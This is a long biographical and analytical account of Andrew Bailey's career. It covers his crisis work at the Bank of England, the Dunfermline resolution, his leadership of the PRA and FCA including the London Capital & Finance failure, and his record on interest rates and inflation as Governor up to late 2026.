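# Andrew Bailey: career and record, from the Bank of England to the Financial Stability Board

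## From economic history to bank supervision, 1985–2016

Andrew Bailey is a British central banker. He has been Governor of the Bank of England since 16 March 2020, and his term runs to 15 March 2028. He has also chaired the Financial Stability Board since 1 July 2025. He joined the Bank in 1985 and has worked there since, apart from nearly four years running the Financial Conduct Authority.

Bailey's admirers still see him as an experienced crisis manager, while his critics think he acts late. When the government chose him as Governor, his predecessor Mark Carney called him "widely and deeply respected for his leadership managing the financial crisis", in an announcement by the Bank of England (2019). Less than three months later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Appointment of Andrew Bailey as Governor of the Bank of England* (2020) judged him fit for the job, and in the next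 paragraph recorded "serious concerns" about the regulator he was leaving. The admirers' case rests mostly on his work in 2007–2011, when few people outside finance knew his name and other people took many of the biggest decisions.

### Who does what

The Bank of England is the United Kingdom's central bank. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), chaired by the Governor, sets Bank Rate, the interest rate that influences what lenders charge borrowers and pay savers. The committee targets 2% inflation. A separate Financial Policy Committee (FPC) identifies risks to the financial system as a whole and acts on them.

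Prudential regulation is about whether a bank or insurer could survive heavy losses, while conduct regulation is about how a firm treats its customers and behaves in markets. A bank can be financially sound and still sell its customers useless insurance. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) handled both kinds of regulation until April 2013. Since then the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank, has handled prudential regulation of banks and insurers, and the separate Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has regulated conduct.

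The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that the G20 governments set up in 2009 to monitor the global financial system and make recommendations. A gilt is a UK government bond. When gilt prices fall, borrowing costs rise for the government and for many people.

### Cotton mills, then Threadneedle Street

Bailey took a first in history at Queens' College, Cambridge, in 1981 and stayed on for a doctorate in economic history. His Bank of England CV, *Andrew Bailey*, dates the doctorate to 1984, as does the library record for Bailey (1984), though some references give 1985.

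In his thesis, *The impact of the Napoleonic Wars on the development of the cotton industry in Lancashire*, Bailey tested the idea that Britain had industrialised more slowly than people used to think. He studied factory cotton, the leading sector of the period. He used records of the Poor Rate, a local property tax, to reconstruct a picture of the cotton factories in Manchester and Bolton, and found empty factory space, firms sharing mills and landlords building factories to let. He then used company accounts, mainly those of two spinners, McConnel & Kennedy in Manchester and William Gray in Bolton, to calculate their investment, output, stocks and profits, and how much of their capacity they used.

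After a year as a research officer at the London School of Economics, he joined the Bank, starting in international capital markets. He spent part of 1987 on secondment to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led a group on developing-country debt and worked in banking supervision from 1989 to 1994. He was private secretary to the Governor from 1996 to 1999, the period in which the Bank gained the power to set interest rates. He headed the international economic analysis division from 1999 to 2003, then led British work on Iraq's currency exchange.

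He had never sat on the MPC before he became Governor, as Busca pointed out in *The Bank of England has a new governor* shortly before Bailey took over. He was familiar with monetary policy, though, from his four years in economic analysis and from co-writing a 2008 journal article on whether deliberation had mattered in the Federal Reserve's turn against inflation in 1979.

In January 2004 Bailey became Chief Cashier, a post the public knows for its signature on banknotes. UPI noted that his appeared on every note the Bank issued after his appointment. He was also executive director for banking, in charge of the Bank's own banking business: its notes, its customers' accounts, and the systems through which banks settle payments with each other. This work was mostly routine until August 2007, when money markets seized up and the Bank made him responsible for its special operations to deal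 with banks in trouble.

### Lending in secret

Emergency liquidity assistance is a last-resort loan to a bank that can no longer raise cash in the market. In October 2008, after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) both needed it. *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (Plenderleith, 2012) reconstructed the episode for the Bank's directors.

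HBOS first used the Bank of England's support on 1 October and RBS on 7 October. For sterling, the two banks swapped mortgages and other loans for Treasury bills, which are far easier to turn into cash. The Bank lent them the bills for a fee of 200 basis points (2%). RBS also borrowed up to $25 billion. On 17 October the total reached £61.5 billion, and the Treasury had promised to cover losses on only about £10.6 billion of that. Both banks had repaid everything by mid-January 2009. The public learned of the support in November 2009.

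Mervyn King, then Governor, asked for authority to lend, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer gave it. King consulted a small committee of the Bank's directors. An internal Resolution Committee dealt with operational decisions, and Bailey's Banking Services Directorate managed the sterling lending. Bailey therefore ran a large part of the operation but did not make the decision to lend.

Plenderleith thought the choice was right, since HBOS would very probably have shut within days otherwise. A central bank should lend only to banks that are broadly solvent, and by his account these two met the test only because the government was about to put capital into them. The FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) took a similar view of HBOS, tracing its shortage of cash in large part to underlying worries about its solvency. The loans kept both banks open until the government could buy into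 them, which was a real achievement but a narrower one than saving the banks.

Plenderleith praised the Bank's execution, with reservations. The Bank responded fast, but its staff put some features together at the last minute, which raised the risk of an operational mistake. He credited the staff as a whole, while Bailey has claimed a larger role for himself. At a House of Commons Treasury Committee hearing in March 2020, the chair asked whether a "safe pair of hands" could also be nimble, and Bailey replied that he had "led many of the operations that the Bank did during the crisis". The evidence supports this claim if "operations" is taken literally.

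### Dunfermline: how to take a bank apart

The failure of Dunfermline Building Society was much smaller but shows more of Bailey himself. Dunfermline was Scotland's largest building society, with 34 branches and more than 350,000 customers. Building societies are owned by their members, and their main business is to turn savings into home loans, but Dunfermline had strayed from that model. According to the House of Commons Scottish Affairs Committee's *Dunfermline Building Society* (2009), its commercial property lending grew from £112 million in 2004 to £628 million in 2008. It bought £467 million of other lenders' mortgages shortly before that market collapsed. It also spent £31.4 million on a computer project that produced a system unable to handle mortgages.

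In October 2008 the FSA ran a stress test, which estimates a firm's losses in a severe downturn, and found the society £20 million short of capital. By March 2009 the shortfall was £60 million, and the FSA thought even that amount would secure the society for only the next two years. Three other societies looked into a merger, but none went ahead. The building societies' trade body offered £30 million if the government matched it, but the Chancellor refused.

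What came next was resolution, the orderly handling of a failing bank by the authorities. Parliament had created a legal regime for it only that February, and Dunfermline was the first case. The law split the work between three bodies:

- The FSA judged whether the firm was failing, with no reasonable prospect of recovery.
- The Bank of England then chose the tool: a sale to a private buyer, a transfer to a temporary "bridge bank" under the Bank's ownership, or a special insolvency procedure.
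- The Treasury decided anything that involved public money, including nationalisation.

The FSA made its finding on Saturday 28 March. Over the weekend the Bank ran an auction and received four bids. By Monday it had split the society into three. Nationwide, the largest British building society, took the savers, the branches, the head office and £1,022 million of good mortgages. A bridge bank took the loans to housing associations. The rest, mainly commercial property loans and mortgages bought from other lenders, went into administration, and the accountants KPMG began recovering what they could.

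The sums involved confused some of the MPs. Nationwide took on £2,353 million of retail deposits, plus wholesale ones, all of which are debts owed to the depositors. It received far less than that in mortgages, so the Treasury filled the gap with £1.6 billion in cash. The committee's chairman asked why a fraction of that could not have saved the society. Bailey answered that the £1.6 billion was funding, and most of it would come back as the administrators collected on the loans left behind. The £60 million was capital, the excess of assets over debts that absorbs losses, and nobody could count on getting it back.

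He had two further objections to putting in the £60 million. The first was that the press and commentators would at once have called it "a band aid type solution", depositors would not have regained their confidence, and the problem would soon have returned. The second was that the society could not have afforded it. At an illustrative interest rate of 10%, £60 million would have cost £6 million a year, and the society had never made much more than that in a year. He agreed that Dunfermline could not be saved as a whole.

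Jim Faulds, the society's former chairman, disagreed. He took responsibility for the society's plight, but he thought £30 million would have been enough and complained that his board could not get the Bank and the Treasury to meet with it. His former chief executive, Graeme Dalziel, pointed to West Bromwich Building Society, which stayed independent in June 2009 by exchanging £182.5 million of its debt for a new kind of loss-absorbing share. The MPs thought it "obvious" that Dunfermline could not have survived alone, but they wanted the authorities to say whether they had considered the West Bromwich solution. They also regretted that the board had felt uninformed about the standards it had to meet.

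Later figures support Bailey's side. Makhija's (2024) case study of the restructuring, *United Kingdom*, found that the Treasury recovered its £1.6 billion, partly from the liquidation and partly through £521 million from the industry-funded deposit insurance scheme. Winding up a lender can increase its losses, but £60 million still looks far too small against a shortfall of that size, and £30 million even more so.

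Bailey was most personally involved in the bridge bank, as its chairman and chief executive. He believed Dunfermline was the second-largest lender to social housing in Scotland, and housing associations were relying on loans it had already promised. According to the Bank of England's *Report under Section 80(1) of the Banking Act 2009* (2010), only four operational staff transferred with the business, so the accountants Ernst & Young supplied much of the management for £2.3 million. By mid-May the bridge bank had advanced £10.2 million to Scottish landlords. A second auction drew two bids. Nationwide won again, paid £377 million and completed the purchase on 1 July, three months after the split.

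The Dunfermline transfer order mistakenly sent some of the commercial property loans to Nationwide. KPMG spotted the error, and a statutory instrument corrected it. But savers kept their money and their branches, and Bailey told MPs in May that deposits had not flowed out. The Bank still includes the Dunfermline transfer document as an annex to its *Operational guide to transfer resolution*.

The FSA triggered Dunfermline's resolution, and the Chancellor refused to provide capital. The Bank decided how to split the society and chose the buyer. Bailey was the executive in charge, reporting to the Deputy Governor, Paul Tucker. He was then only acting head of the Special Resolution Unit, the Bank's new team for such cases. His CV lists him as "Head of Resolution" from 2007, which must refer to his earlier crisis work, because the unit dates from February 2009. He got the post permanently that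 June, and King cited Dunfermline as a success in the announcement, the Bank of England's *Special Resolution Unit* (2009).

### From undertaker to doctor

Bailey had told the Scottish Affairs Committee that the Bank came in only "at that very late point in the whole story". The FSA had been responsible for the earlier stages, and the committee was scathing about its handling of them. In the committee's view, the FSA had never given Dunfermline adequate specific warnings. In April 2011 Bailey joined the FSA as director of UK banks and building societies, keeping his rank at the Bank. According to the Bank of England's biography of him, he took charge of all the FSA's prudential supervision in July 2012, shortly after he became a voting member of the interim FPC. When the government broke up the FSA on 1 April 2013, he became the first chief executive of the PRA and a Deputy Governor of the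 Bank.

The PRA aimed to make bank failures rarer and to limit the harm to everyone else, without promising to prevent every failure. Making failure rarer required banks to have more capital. A bank with £100 of assets and £97 of debts becomes insolvent if it loses £4, while one with £90 of debts remains solvent. Regulators had raised capital requirements after the crisis and made banks hold a buffer of assets that are easy to sell. Plenderleith saw a side benefit in the buffer, since supervisors get an early warning when a bank starts to use it.

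Making a bank failure survivable meant planning for it in advance. The Bank of England's *Planning to fail* describes the aim as preserving a failing firm's critical functions, not the firm. For a small lender, that can mean insolvency or a transfer like Dunfermline's. The largest banks can't be auctioned over a weekend, so the method for them is "bail-in", which turns a bank's debts into shares and makes its creditors absorb the loss.

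The Bank's list of *Past resolution actions* has no entries between a tiny mortgage company in 2011 and Silicon Valley Bank UK in 2023, so none date from Bailey's time running the PRA. The Co-operative Bank came closest to resolution. In 2013 it had to fill a £1.5 billion hole in its capital, and its bondholders ended up with most of the shares. Private investors took the loss and the bank kept trading, which is roughly what the new approach was meant to achieve, although much of the damage predated the PRA. Bailey's three years there also coincided with an economic recovery, so they were not a hard test of his supervision.

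The most difficult review of Bailey's time at the PRA dealt with supervision that predated his arrival at the FSA in 2011. The HBOS report of November 2015, produced jointly by the PRA and the FCA, held the bank's board and senior managers ultimately responsible. It also bluntly criticised the FSA. According to Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Publication of the PRA and FCA review into the failure of HBOS*, the FSA's supervisors failed to appreciate the full extent of the bank's risks and were unable to step in before it was too late. Under Bailey's leadership, the PRA had thus endorsed a demanding standard, that a regulator should foresee trouble and act while it can still help. Eight months later he left to run the FCA.

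## Running the Financial Conduct Authority, 2016–2020

Bailey became chief executive of the FCA on 1 July 2016. He had not applied for the job, and shortly before leaving he described it as "hellishly tough at times". His critics point to the firms whose customers lost money during his tenure. The True and Fair Campaign, led by the investment manager Gina Miller, listed them in "Asleep at the Wheel", and the Conservative MP Steve Baker confronted Bailey with the list at a House of Commons Treasury Committee hearing in March 2020. It included a currency broker, a peer-to-peer lender and a suspended investment fund. The most damaging entry was London Capital & Finance (LCF), whose collapse led to an official inquiry that named Bailey.

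### London Capital & Finance

LCF raised money to lend to businesses by selling bonds to the public. These "mini-bonds" ran for up to five years and, according to City AM's *FCA failed to properly regulate London Capital & Finance, inquiry finds*, offered returns as high as 8%. Buyers were lending to LCF, so they could lose their money if its borrowers failed to repay.

The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between the activities a regulator oversees and those it does not. Issuing LCF's bonds was outside the perimeter, but advertising them was inside. The firm also held FCA authorisation. It had started with a consumer credit licence from another regulator, the Office of Fair Trading, and later gained permission for corporate finance work that it did not do. LCF could therefore truthfully tell savers that the FCA regulated it, and disclose only in the small print that the bonds were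 unregulated.

Dame Elizabeth Gloster, the former Court of Appeal judge who led the inquiry, called this the "halo effect". She met well over 100 bondholders, all of whom had assumed the FCA was monitoring the firm in some way. From late 2017 LCF also sold its bonds as ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, although the bonds did not qualify.

People had been warning the FCA about London Capital & Finance (LCF) for years. King reported in *IFA frustrated over FCA's silence after LC&F warning* that a financial adviser, Neil Liversidge, wrote to the regulator in 2015 to say LCF's bonds were unsuitable for unsophisticated savers. Between July 2016 and February 2018, one person telephoned the FCA 15 times with detailed concerns. In January 2017, an anonymous source wrote to the Metropolitan Police and copied in the FCA. According to Comsure's *London Capital & Finance scandal* (2020), the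 letter alleged that LCF had raised £30 million and passed it to related companies "controlled by the main players". FCA staff contacted the detective who had received the letter and then closed the matter.

If the £30 million figure was right, most of the money that savers put into LCF arrived after that letter.

FCA staff had also noticed problems, and intervened six times over misleading LCF advertisements. Each time, LCF changed the advertisement but later resumed its earlier practices. The FCA could have published details of all six cases under its power over such promotions, and New City Agenda's *London Capital & Finance* calls its failure to make full use of that power "inexplicable and inexcusable". Some staff at the FCA's contact centre told callers that LCF was reputable because it was authorised, or wrongly said that the industry's compensation scheme covered the bonds.

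The FCA finally made an unannounced visit to LCF on 10 December 2018 and stopped it from issuing new promotions. LCF went into administration on 30 January 2019. It had taken £237 million from 11,625 people, an average of just over £20,000 each. The administrators first thought bondholders might recover as little as 20% of their money from the firm's assets, and later raised the figure to 25%. They also reported "highly suspicious transactions" that had moved large sums to a small group of connected people. Taxpayers funded a compensation scheme of about £120 million, according to Bond Review's *London Capital and Finance bondholders to be bailed out*.

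The FCA appointed Gloster in July 2019, on the Treasury's orders. Gloster (2020), in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, concluded that the FCA had not supervised LCF in a way that met the regulator's legal objectives. She thought the FCA's powers were adequate. It could ask whether an authorised firm was "fit and proper" whatever that firm was selling, and the advertising rules would have worked if LCF had complied with them. She found that the FCA lacked clear internal instructions. Nobody had told call-handlers to pass on allegations of fraud about unregulated business, and nobody connected the calls, the letter and the repeated advertising breaches.

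She did not estimate how much an earlier intervention would have saved, but thought it at least possible that one would have reduced the losses. She was more definite that faster action in the final weeks would have kept some savers' money out of LCF.

The FCA accepted all nine recommendations that Gloster addressed to it alone. It also fined PwC, one of LCF's auditors, which LexisNexis' *FCA fines PwC £15m over LCF scandal* (2024) reported as its first penalty on an audit firm. Gloster had already rejected the idea that the auditors' work excused the regulator. MPs were at least as harsh as Gloster, and the Treasury Committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2021) called the episode one of the largest conduct regulatory failures in three decades.

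### Steelworkers and Woodford

London Capital & Finance was an awkward case because so much of its business was outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter. Critics also cite two other failures that happened largely inside it.

A defined-benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life. From 2015 the government's "pension freedoms" gave people more ways to spend their retirement savings, and many exchanged guaranteed pensions for a lump sum. Members of the British Steel Pension Scheme had to decide what to do with theirs in 2017, when their employer restructured the scheme. Nearly 8,000 of them transferred out, taking about £2.8 billion. Their advisers needed the FCA's permission to advise on transfers, and the FCA later judged almost half of the advice it reviewed to be unsuitable.

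Bailey told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the government had introduced the pension freedoms too quickly and left the FCA in "a catch-up process". About 370 firms, roughly 12% of the market, had stopped giving transfer advice over the previous two or three years, either by choice or because the FCA thought they were not up to it. Their withdrawal came too late for many steelworkers, because a pension transfer is very hard to undo.

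The Woodford Equity Income Fund, run by the well-known stock-picker Neil Woodford, suspended withdrawals in June 2019, when it was worth about £3.7 billion. Investors were entitled to withdraw their money on any working day, but too much of the fund was in assets that would take months to sell.

### Bailey's defence

At the March 2020 hearing Bailey argued that the FCA's design had not suited its job. Its designers had worked in 2011 and 2012, when the scandals at big banks involved rigged interest rates, rigged currency markets and useless payment protection insurance, so they built a regulator that concentrated on misconduct at large firms. At first it oversaw about 25,000 firms. When it took over consumer credit in 2014, the total rose to about 59,000. Nearly all the new firms were small, and nobody had properly supervised them before.

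He also said that he had changed the FCA's attitude to the perimeter. Until he arrived, its staff had treated anything outside it as a low priority. Bailey wrote a new mission statement, finished in spring 2017, under which the FCA would act outside the perimeter where it saw a clear need and was able to. Some people objected that Parliament had set the perimeter for a reason. He thought staying within it was wrong "because bad things were happening out there".

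Bailey had less control over the FCA's perimeter, the boundary of what it regulates. Only Parliament can change it, and he complained that getting the law changed was slow and cumbersome. His best example was "mortgage prisoners", borrowers who cannot switch to a cheaper loan. He had argued repeatedly that only a change to the perimeter would solve their problem, but it had not been made. Harriett Baldwin, a former Treasury minister, reminded him, however, of the case of a firm called Collateral, in which the FCA had the powers it needed and the problem was errors in its own public register of firms. Bailey admitted that the state of the register had surprised him.

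Bailey was proudest of the FCA's crackdown on high-cost credit, which covered payday loans, rent-to-own shops, doorstep lending and overdraft charges. He estimated that it saved borrowers, many of them very poor, about £1.5 billion a year. The saving was only partly his doing, because the cap on the cost of payday loans dated from January 2015, before he took over. Rushanara Ali, a Labour MP, suggested that pressure from Parliament had also helped, but Bailey insisted that the FCA had acted on its own initiative.

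He did more to change finance with a speech in July 2017, when he announced that after 2021 the FCA would no longer persuade or compel banks to contribute to LIBOR. This benchmark interest rate was based on what banks said they would pay to borrow from one another, and it set the payments on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Traders had rigged it, but the deeper problem by 2017 was that banks had almost stopped borrowing in this way. Bailey said that for one version of the rate, the banks involved had made just 15 qualifying trades in all of 2016. His announcement gave users more than four years to prepare, and most versions of LIBOR ended on schedule. This is the best evidence against the charge that Bailey always acts late, because he forced the market to deal with the weakness before the benchmark failed.

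### Inherited, or his own doing?

Bailey has good evidence that he took over an organisation in trouble. The FCA's two heads of supervision, Megan Butler and Jonathan Davidson, had commissioned a review from PA Consulting before he arrived, and they received it in his first month. PA found that teams shared information only informally, and that important parts of the supervisory divisions missed discussions of risk. Bailey told the Treasury Committee in February 2021 that the contact centre took 200,000 calls a year and had no system for extracting information from them. Gloster had read a file of LCF calls that FCA staff had picked out for her, but nobody had such a file at the time of the calls.

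This is a fair point about the calls, but it does not explain how the FCA handled the letter of January 2017 or the advertisements. The letter reached someone at the FCA, who left it to the police, and the promotions team knew that LCF kept breaking the rules. Staff did not need a new computer system in either case, but they did need an instruction to look at the whole firm.

Gloster made much the same argument to the Treasury Committee a week before Bailey appeared. She accepted that he had inherited a difficult situation and wanted to change the culture, but she thought "specific, focused changes" could have fixed the relevant problems. The FCA's internal auditors had told it in 2015 to improve the contact centre's training materials, and she found no sign that anyone had acted on this. Bailey said the FCA had issued new guidance in mid-2016 but conceded that it had not solved the problem.

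He had decided to put supervision, systems and training first and leave the organisation's structure alone, because managers had already reorganised it several times in three years. He called this "a very finely balanced decision". The main programme had 20 strands of work, later 23, and took until late summer 2018. Gloster's team found that it had missed three deadlines and saw little sign that the board had challenged the delays. Bailey replied that the board and its committees had discussed the programme nine times, and that it was late partly because he had sent back a risk model that was not good enough.

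The delay is easier to excuse than the lack of stopgaps while the main programme was under way. Rejecting a bad risk model was part of Bailey's job as chief executive, and he pointed out that the PRA's new system of supervision had taken him nearly three years, for far fewer firms. Gloster was not sure that even the finished programme would have caught LCF, given the "glaring red flags" that staff had already missed. If she is right, the delay was not the main problem.

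Bailey inherited the weaknesses, but he had two and a half years to fix the most dangerous ones before LCF collapsed. In its handling of LCF, the FCA under Bailey did not meet the standard of early action that he had endorsed in the HBOS report.

### What he asked Gloster to change

Bailey apologised on the day the Treasury published Gloster's findings. In *Statement from Governor Andrew Bailey on Dame Elizabeth Gloster's Report*, Bailey (2020) described the reforms he had begun and said he was sorry they "did not come in time for LC&F bondholders". Gloster told MPs that this was not enough. She also revealed that he, like others, had asked her not to name individuals as responsible, which she said showed "a lack of judgment".

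Bailey, openly angry, said there had been "a fundamental misunderstanding". By his account, the draft had blurred two meanings of "responsibility": being accountable for an organisation, and being personally to blame for what went wrong. He fully accepted that he was accountable but rejected personal blame, saying he had not known about LCF until around the time the FCA shut it down. He said he had wanted his name removed only if the draft stayed ambiguous.

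The Treasury Committee printed extracts from Bailey's written submission, which partly support both him and Gloster. He had asked her to "delete the reference to 'responsibility'" resting with identifiable people, himself included. His first reason, which he called "a freestanding reason", was that the Treasury had not asked her to attribute responsibility to individuals. That reason would have applied however clear the draft was, so Gloster was entitled to read the submission as she did. But in a passage he read out to MPs, Bailey also asked her, if she kept the word, to make clear that she had made no finding of personal culpability. She did so in the final version, and he said he was content with it.

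Bailey's worry about being misread was reasonable. Even after Gloster added the distinction, City AM ran the subheading "Report finds ex-FCA boss Andrew Bailey at fault". His claim that the request had nothing to do with responsibility is less convincing, because "responsibility" was the word he had asked her to remove.

MPs asked both of them for letters and ruled in June 2021 that Bailey had not misled them. Bailey said the ambiguity had "compelled" him to make his freestanding point. The MPs were not sure that it had, but thought it might well have led him to do so. Gloster stressed that she had found no lack of integrity in any of the three executives she named, and that Bailey had been frank and generous with his time. The FCA's board cancelled performance-related pay for its executive committee for 2019–20. The MPs doubted whether the FCA had met its own standards, since it expects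 senior managers at the firms it regulates to answer individually for failures in their areas.

### The appointment as Governor

All of this came after Bailey had his new job. Sajid Javid, then Chancellor, announced the appointment on 20 December 2019, five months into Gloster's work. Javid had wanted someone of international standing who knew monetary policy, economics and regulation, and he called Bailey the stand-out candidate in a competitive field. Bailey's reputation from the financial crisis clearly helped. But Mel Stride, who chaired the March hearing, mentioned heavy rumours that some people in Downing Street would have preferred another candidate.

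At that hearing Stride asked whether the FCA could have reached LCF sooner. Bailey said he would leave the answer to Gloster. The MPs agreed their report the same day, judging him without the most important evidence about his time at the FCA.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee was satisfied with Bailey's competence and independence. It had "serious concerns" about the FCA's culture and operations and about the industry the FCA regulated, but did not say how much it blamed him for either. It also saw "a gap between public expectations and the current powers and performance of the FCA". Twelve days after the hearing, Bailey took over at the Bank, where the pandemic was already the most urgent problem.

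## Interest rates, inflation and bond purchases, 2020–2026

On 19 March 2020, Bailey's fourth day as Governor, the MPC held an emergency meeting. It cut Bank Rate from 0.25% to 0.1%, the lowest in the Bank's history, and agreed to buy another £200 billion of bonds. Frightened investors had been selling even gilts to raise cash, and Bailey later said that some core markets had come close to meltdown. The selling eased within days.

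Economists call such purchases quantitative easing (QE). The Bank buys gilts from investors and pays with newly created reserves, the deposits that commercial banks hold at the Bank. This raises gilt prices and so lowers long-term interest rates. The Bank first used QE in March 2009 (House of Lords Library, 2021). The MPC approved another £100 billion in June 2020 and £150 billion that November, which took the planned total to £895 billion. About half of that total was a response to the pandemic.

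Bailey has only one of the MPC's nine votes, so he shares the credit and the blame for its decisions. These were the main turning points, with the latest annual inflation figure that members had when they voted:

| Date | Bank Rate | Vote | Latest inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2020 | cut to 0.1% | 9–0 | 1.8% |
| 16 December 2021 | raised to 0.25% | 8–1 | 5.1% |
| 3 August 2023 | raised to 5.25% | 6–3 | 7.9% |
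| 1 August 2024 | cut to 5% | 5–4 | 2.0% |
| 7 August 2025 | cut to 4% | 5–4 | 3.6% |
| 18 December 2025 | cut to 3.75% | 5–4 | 3.2% |
| 5 November 2026 | raised to 4% | 8–1 | 3.5% |

The interest rate rise in August 2023 was the fourteenth in a row. Inflation had peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, a 41-year high, and did not return to the 2% target until May 2024.

### The charge of delay

In July 2021, when inflation was still 2.5%, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Bank of England must spell out the risks of QE* called on the Bank to explain why it expected rising inflation to be short-lived, and why it planned to keep buying bonds until the end of the year. The economy was recovering, the government was spending heavily and households had built up savings. The peers warned that inflation would be much harder to control later. Mervyn King, the former Governor who had introduced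 QE, sat on the committee. According to MoneyWeek's *Quantitative easing*, he thought central banks were calling the price rises "transitory" without making clear why, or what they would do if they were wrong.

Andy Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist, had given a similar warning in February 2021. In May and June he voted to cut the purchase target by £50 billion and lost 8–1 both times. That October Bailey said the Bank "will have to act" on inflation, and many investors expected a rate rise in November. The MPC instead voted 7–2 to hold Bank Rate and 6–3 to complete the bond purchases. Bailey voted with the majority on both. He told MPs he was "very uneasy" about inflation and that the decision had been a close call.

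The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee returned to the subject two years later in *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023). It accepted that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had caused part of the inflation, and that other central banks had also failed to foresee it. But it attributed the persistence of high inflation partly to "errors in the conduct of monetary policy", including too much reliance on inadequate forecasting models. Before the pandemic, people satisfied with the Bank's control of inflation had outnumbered the dissatisfied by about 30 percentage points, but by August 2023 the dissatisfied led by 21 points.

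The peers also thought the Bank lacked diversity of views. According to Tuahene (2023), in *Bank of England reform needed after inflation errors, Lords say*, they said the Bank was unanimous throughout 2020 and 2021 in expecting above-target inflation to be temporary. Haldane's dissents show that this was an overstatement. Critics disagreed about what the Bank had missed. In City AM's *How to fix the Bank of England*, one economist blamed models that could not handle broken supply chains and energy shocks, while Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, thought the Bank had paid too little attention to money and credit.

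### Bailey's answer

Bailey has argued that a series of supply shocks drove inflation up, and that no central bank could have prevented them. Gas prices climbed during 2021, then jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The regulated cap on household energy bills rose by 54% that April. Higher interest rates cannot increase the supply of gas, and they take a year or more to have much effect on prices.

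Bailey said he waited to raise rates in autumn 2021 because of the labour market. The furlough scheme, under which the government paid most of the wages of people with no work to do, ended on 30 September with more than a million jobs still on it. If many of those people had become unemployed, a rate rise would have hit a weakening economy. Most of them kept working or found other jobs, and employers struggled to fill vacancies. Waiting a few weeks for the data was reasonable, but uncertainty about jobs doesn't explain why the Bank kept buying bonds in the meantime.

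By February 2022, Bailey was worried about a second round of inflation, in which workers win higher pay to cover their bills and firms raise prices to cover the pay. A BBC interviewer asked whether he wanted workers not to demand big pay rises, and he answered "Broadly, yes." Gary Smith, leader of the GMB union, called this "a sick joke", and Downing Street distanced itself from the remark. Newspapers pointed out that Bailey's own pay package was worth more than £575,000 a year. In May he told MPs that higher earners in particular should think before asking for large rises.

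The economic reasoning behind the appeal for pay restraint was conventional, but the appeal was a mistake. No single worker can slow inflation by accepting a smaller pay rise, and most people's pay was already rising more slowly than prices. The appeal also made the Bank look as if it wanted wage earners to control inflation for it.

### How much would earlier rises have prevented?

James Cloyne and Patrick Hürtgen estimated in 2016 that raising the policy rate by one percentage point lowers British inflation by up to one point after two to three years. The MPC's own rule of thumb, from 1999, is that a one-point rise held for a year lowers inflation by only 0.2 to 0.4 points about two years later.

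If the MPC had raised Bank Rate by a full percentage point in mid-2021, inflation would have been at most a point lower, even on the larger estimate, and most of the benefit would have come after the peak. Inflation peaked nine points above target. Preventing all of that overshoot would have taken a Bank Rate of roughly 9% in 2020, when much of the economy was shut, and nobody proposed a rate near that level.

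A comparison with other countries also suggests that a few months' delay in raising interest rates had little effect on peak inflation. The Bank of England raised rates first of the three central banks below, but Britain still had the highest inflation.

| | First rate rise | Peak inflation | Inflation in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | December 2021 | 11.1% (October 2022) | 10.1% |
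| Euro area | July 2022 | 10.6% (October 2022) | 6.9% |
| United States | March 2022 | 9.1% (June 2022) | 5.0% |

The last column reflects worse on Bailey, because it shows that inflation fell much more slowly in Britain than elsewhere. Part of the reason was the energy price cap, which passes changes in wholesale prices on to households after a lag. But by summer 2023 regular pay, which interest rates can influence, was growing by nearly 8% a year. In a study that year, Jonathan Haskel, then an MPC member, worked with Josh Martin and Lennart Brandt. They attributed most of the initial surge in inflation to energy, food and shortages, and found that the tight labour market mattered more as time went on.

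Standard estimates may also understate the effect of raising interest rates early. They come mostly from periods of low inflation, and they may miss the benefit of convincing people from the start that inflation will not last. Allowing for that, the delay in raising rates probably explains little of the 11.1% peak in inflation and more of the slow fall afterwards. The critics have a stronger case on QE, because the Bank was still stimulating the economy months after its chief economist had voted for less stimulus.

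### The Bernanke review

The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report, published in April 2024, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and outside forecasters. It also found that the Bank's staff worked with outdated software, and that its main economic model had such serious shortcomings that staff had to adjust its results using their own judgement.

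Bernanke made 12 recommendations. He wanted the Bank to modernise its software, overhaul the model and learn more systematically from its errors. He also wanted it to rely less on one central forecast and to publish scenarios showing how it would respond if, say, wages rose faster than expected. He advised dropping the "fan charts" that the Bank had long used to show its uncertainty. He did not say whether the MPC should have raised rates sooner.

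The Bank promised to act on all 12 recommendations and began to use scenarios more prominently in late 2024. In November 2025 it published each MPC member's views for the first time, and these showed members disagreeing about the staff's central projection, according to Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision*. Publishing the views answers part of the Lords' complaint about groupthink, because outsiders can now see what each member argued.

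### Close votes, then another energy shock

The committee was almost evenly split when those views were published. Bailey voted to cut interest rates in August 2025, switched to holding them at 4% in November, and switched back in December to support the cut to 3.75%. Each decision passed 5–4, so his vote was decisive, as was that of every other member of the majority.

More cuts seemed likely in 2026 until war broke out in the Middle East at the end of February. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. Bailey said the war had taken the expected cuts "off the table" (Norman, 2026, *Interest rate cut is ‘off the table’, says Bank of England governor*). The MPC held Bank Rate at six meetings in a row. At the sixth, on 17 September, it voted 6–3 to hold, and Bailey warned that rates would probably have to rise if the conflict dragged on (Lyon,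 2026, *Bank of England HOLDS interest rates and overhauls bond sale programme*).

The committee raised interest rates on 5 November. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the one dissenter wanted a larger rise, to 4.25%. Inflation was 3.5%, and the Bank expected it to reach about 5% by mid-2027. The committee still saw little sign of higher energy costs spreading to wages and other prices. But the economy had been stronger than expected, and members judged that enough pressure was building to justify a rise. They also thought that five years of high inflation might have made firms quicker to raise prices and workers quicker to bargain for more pay.

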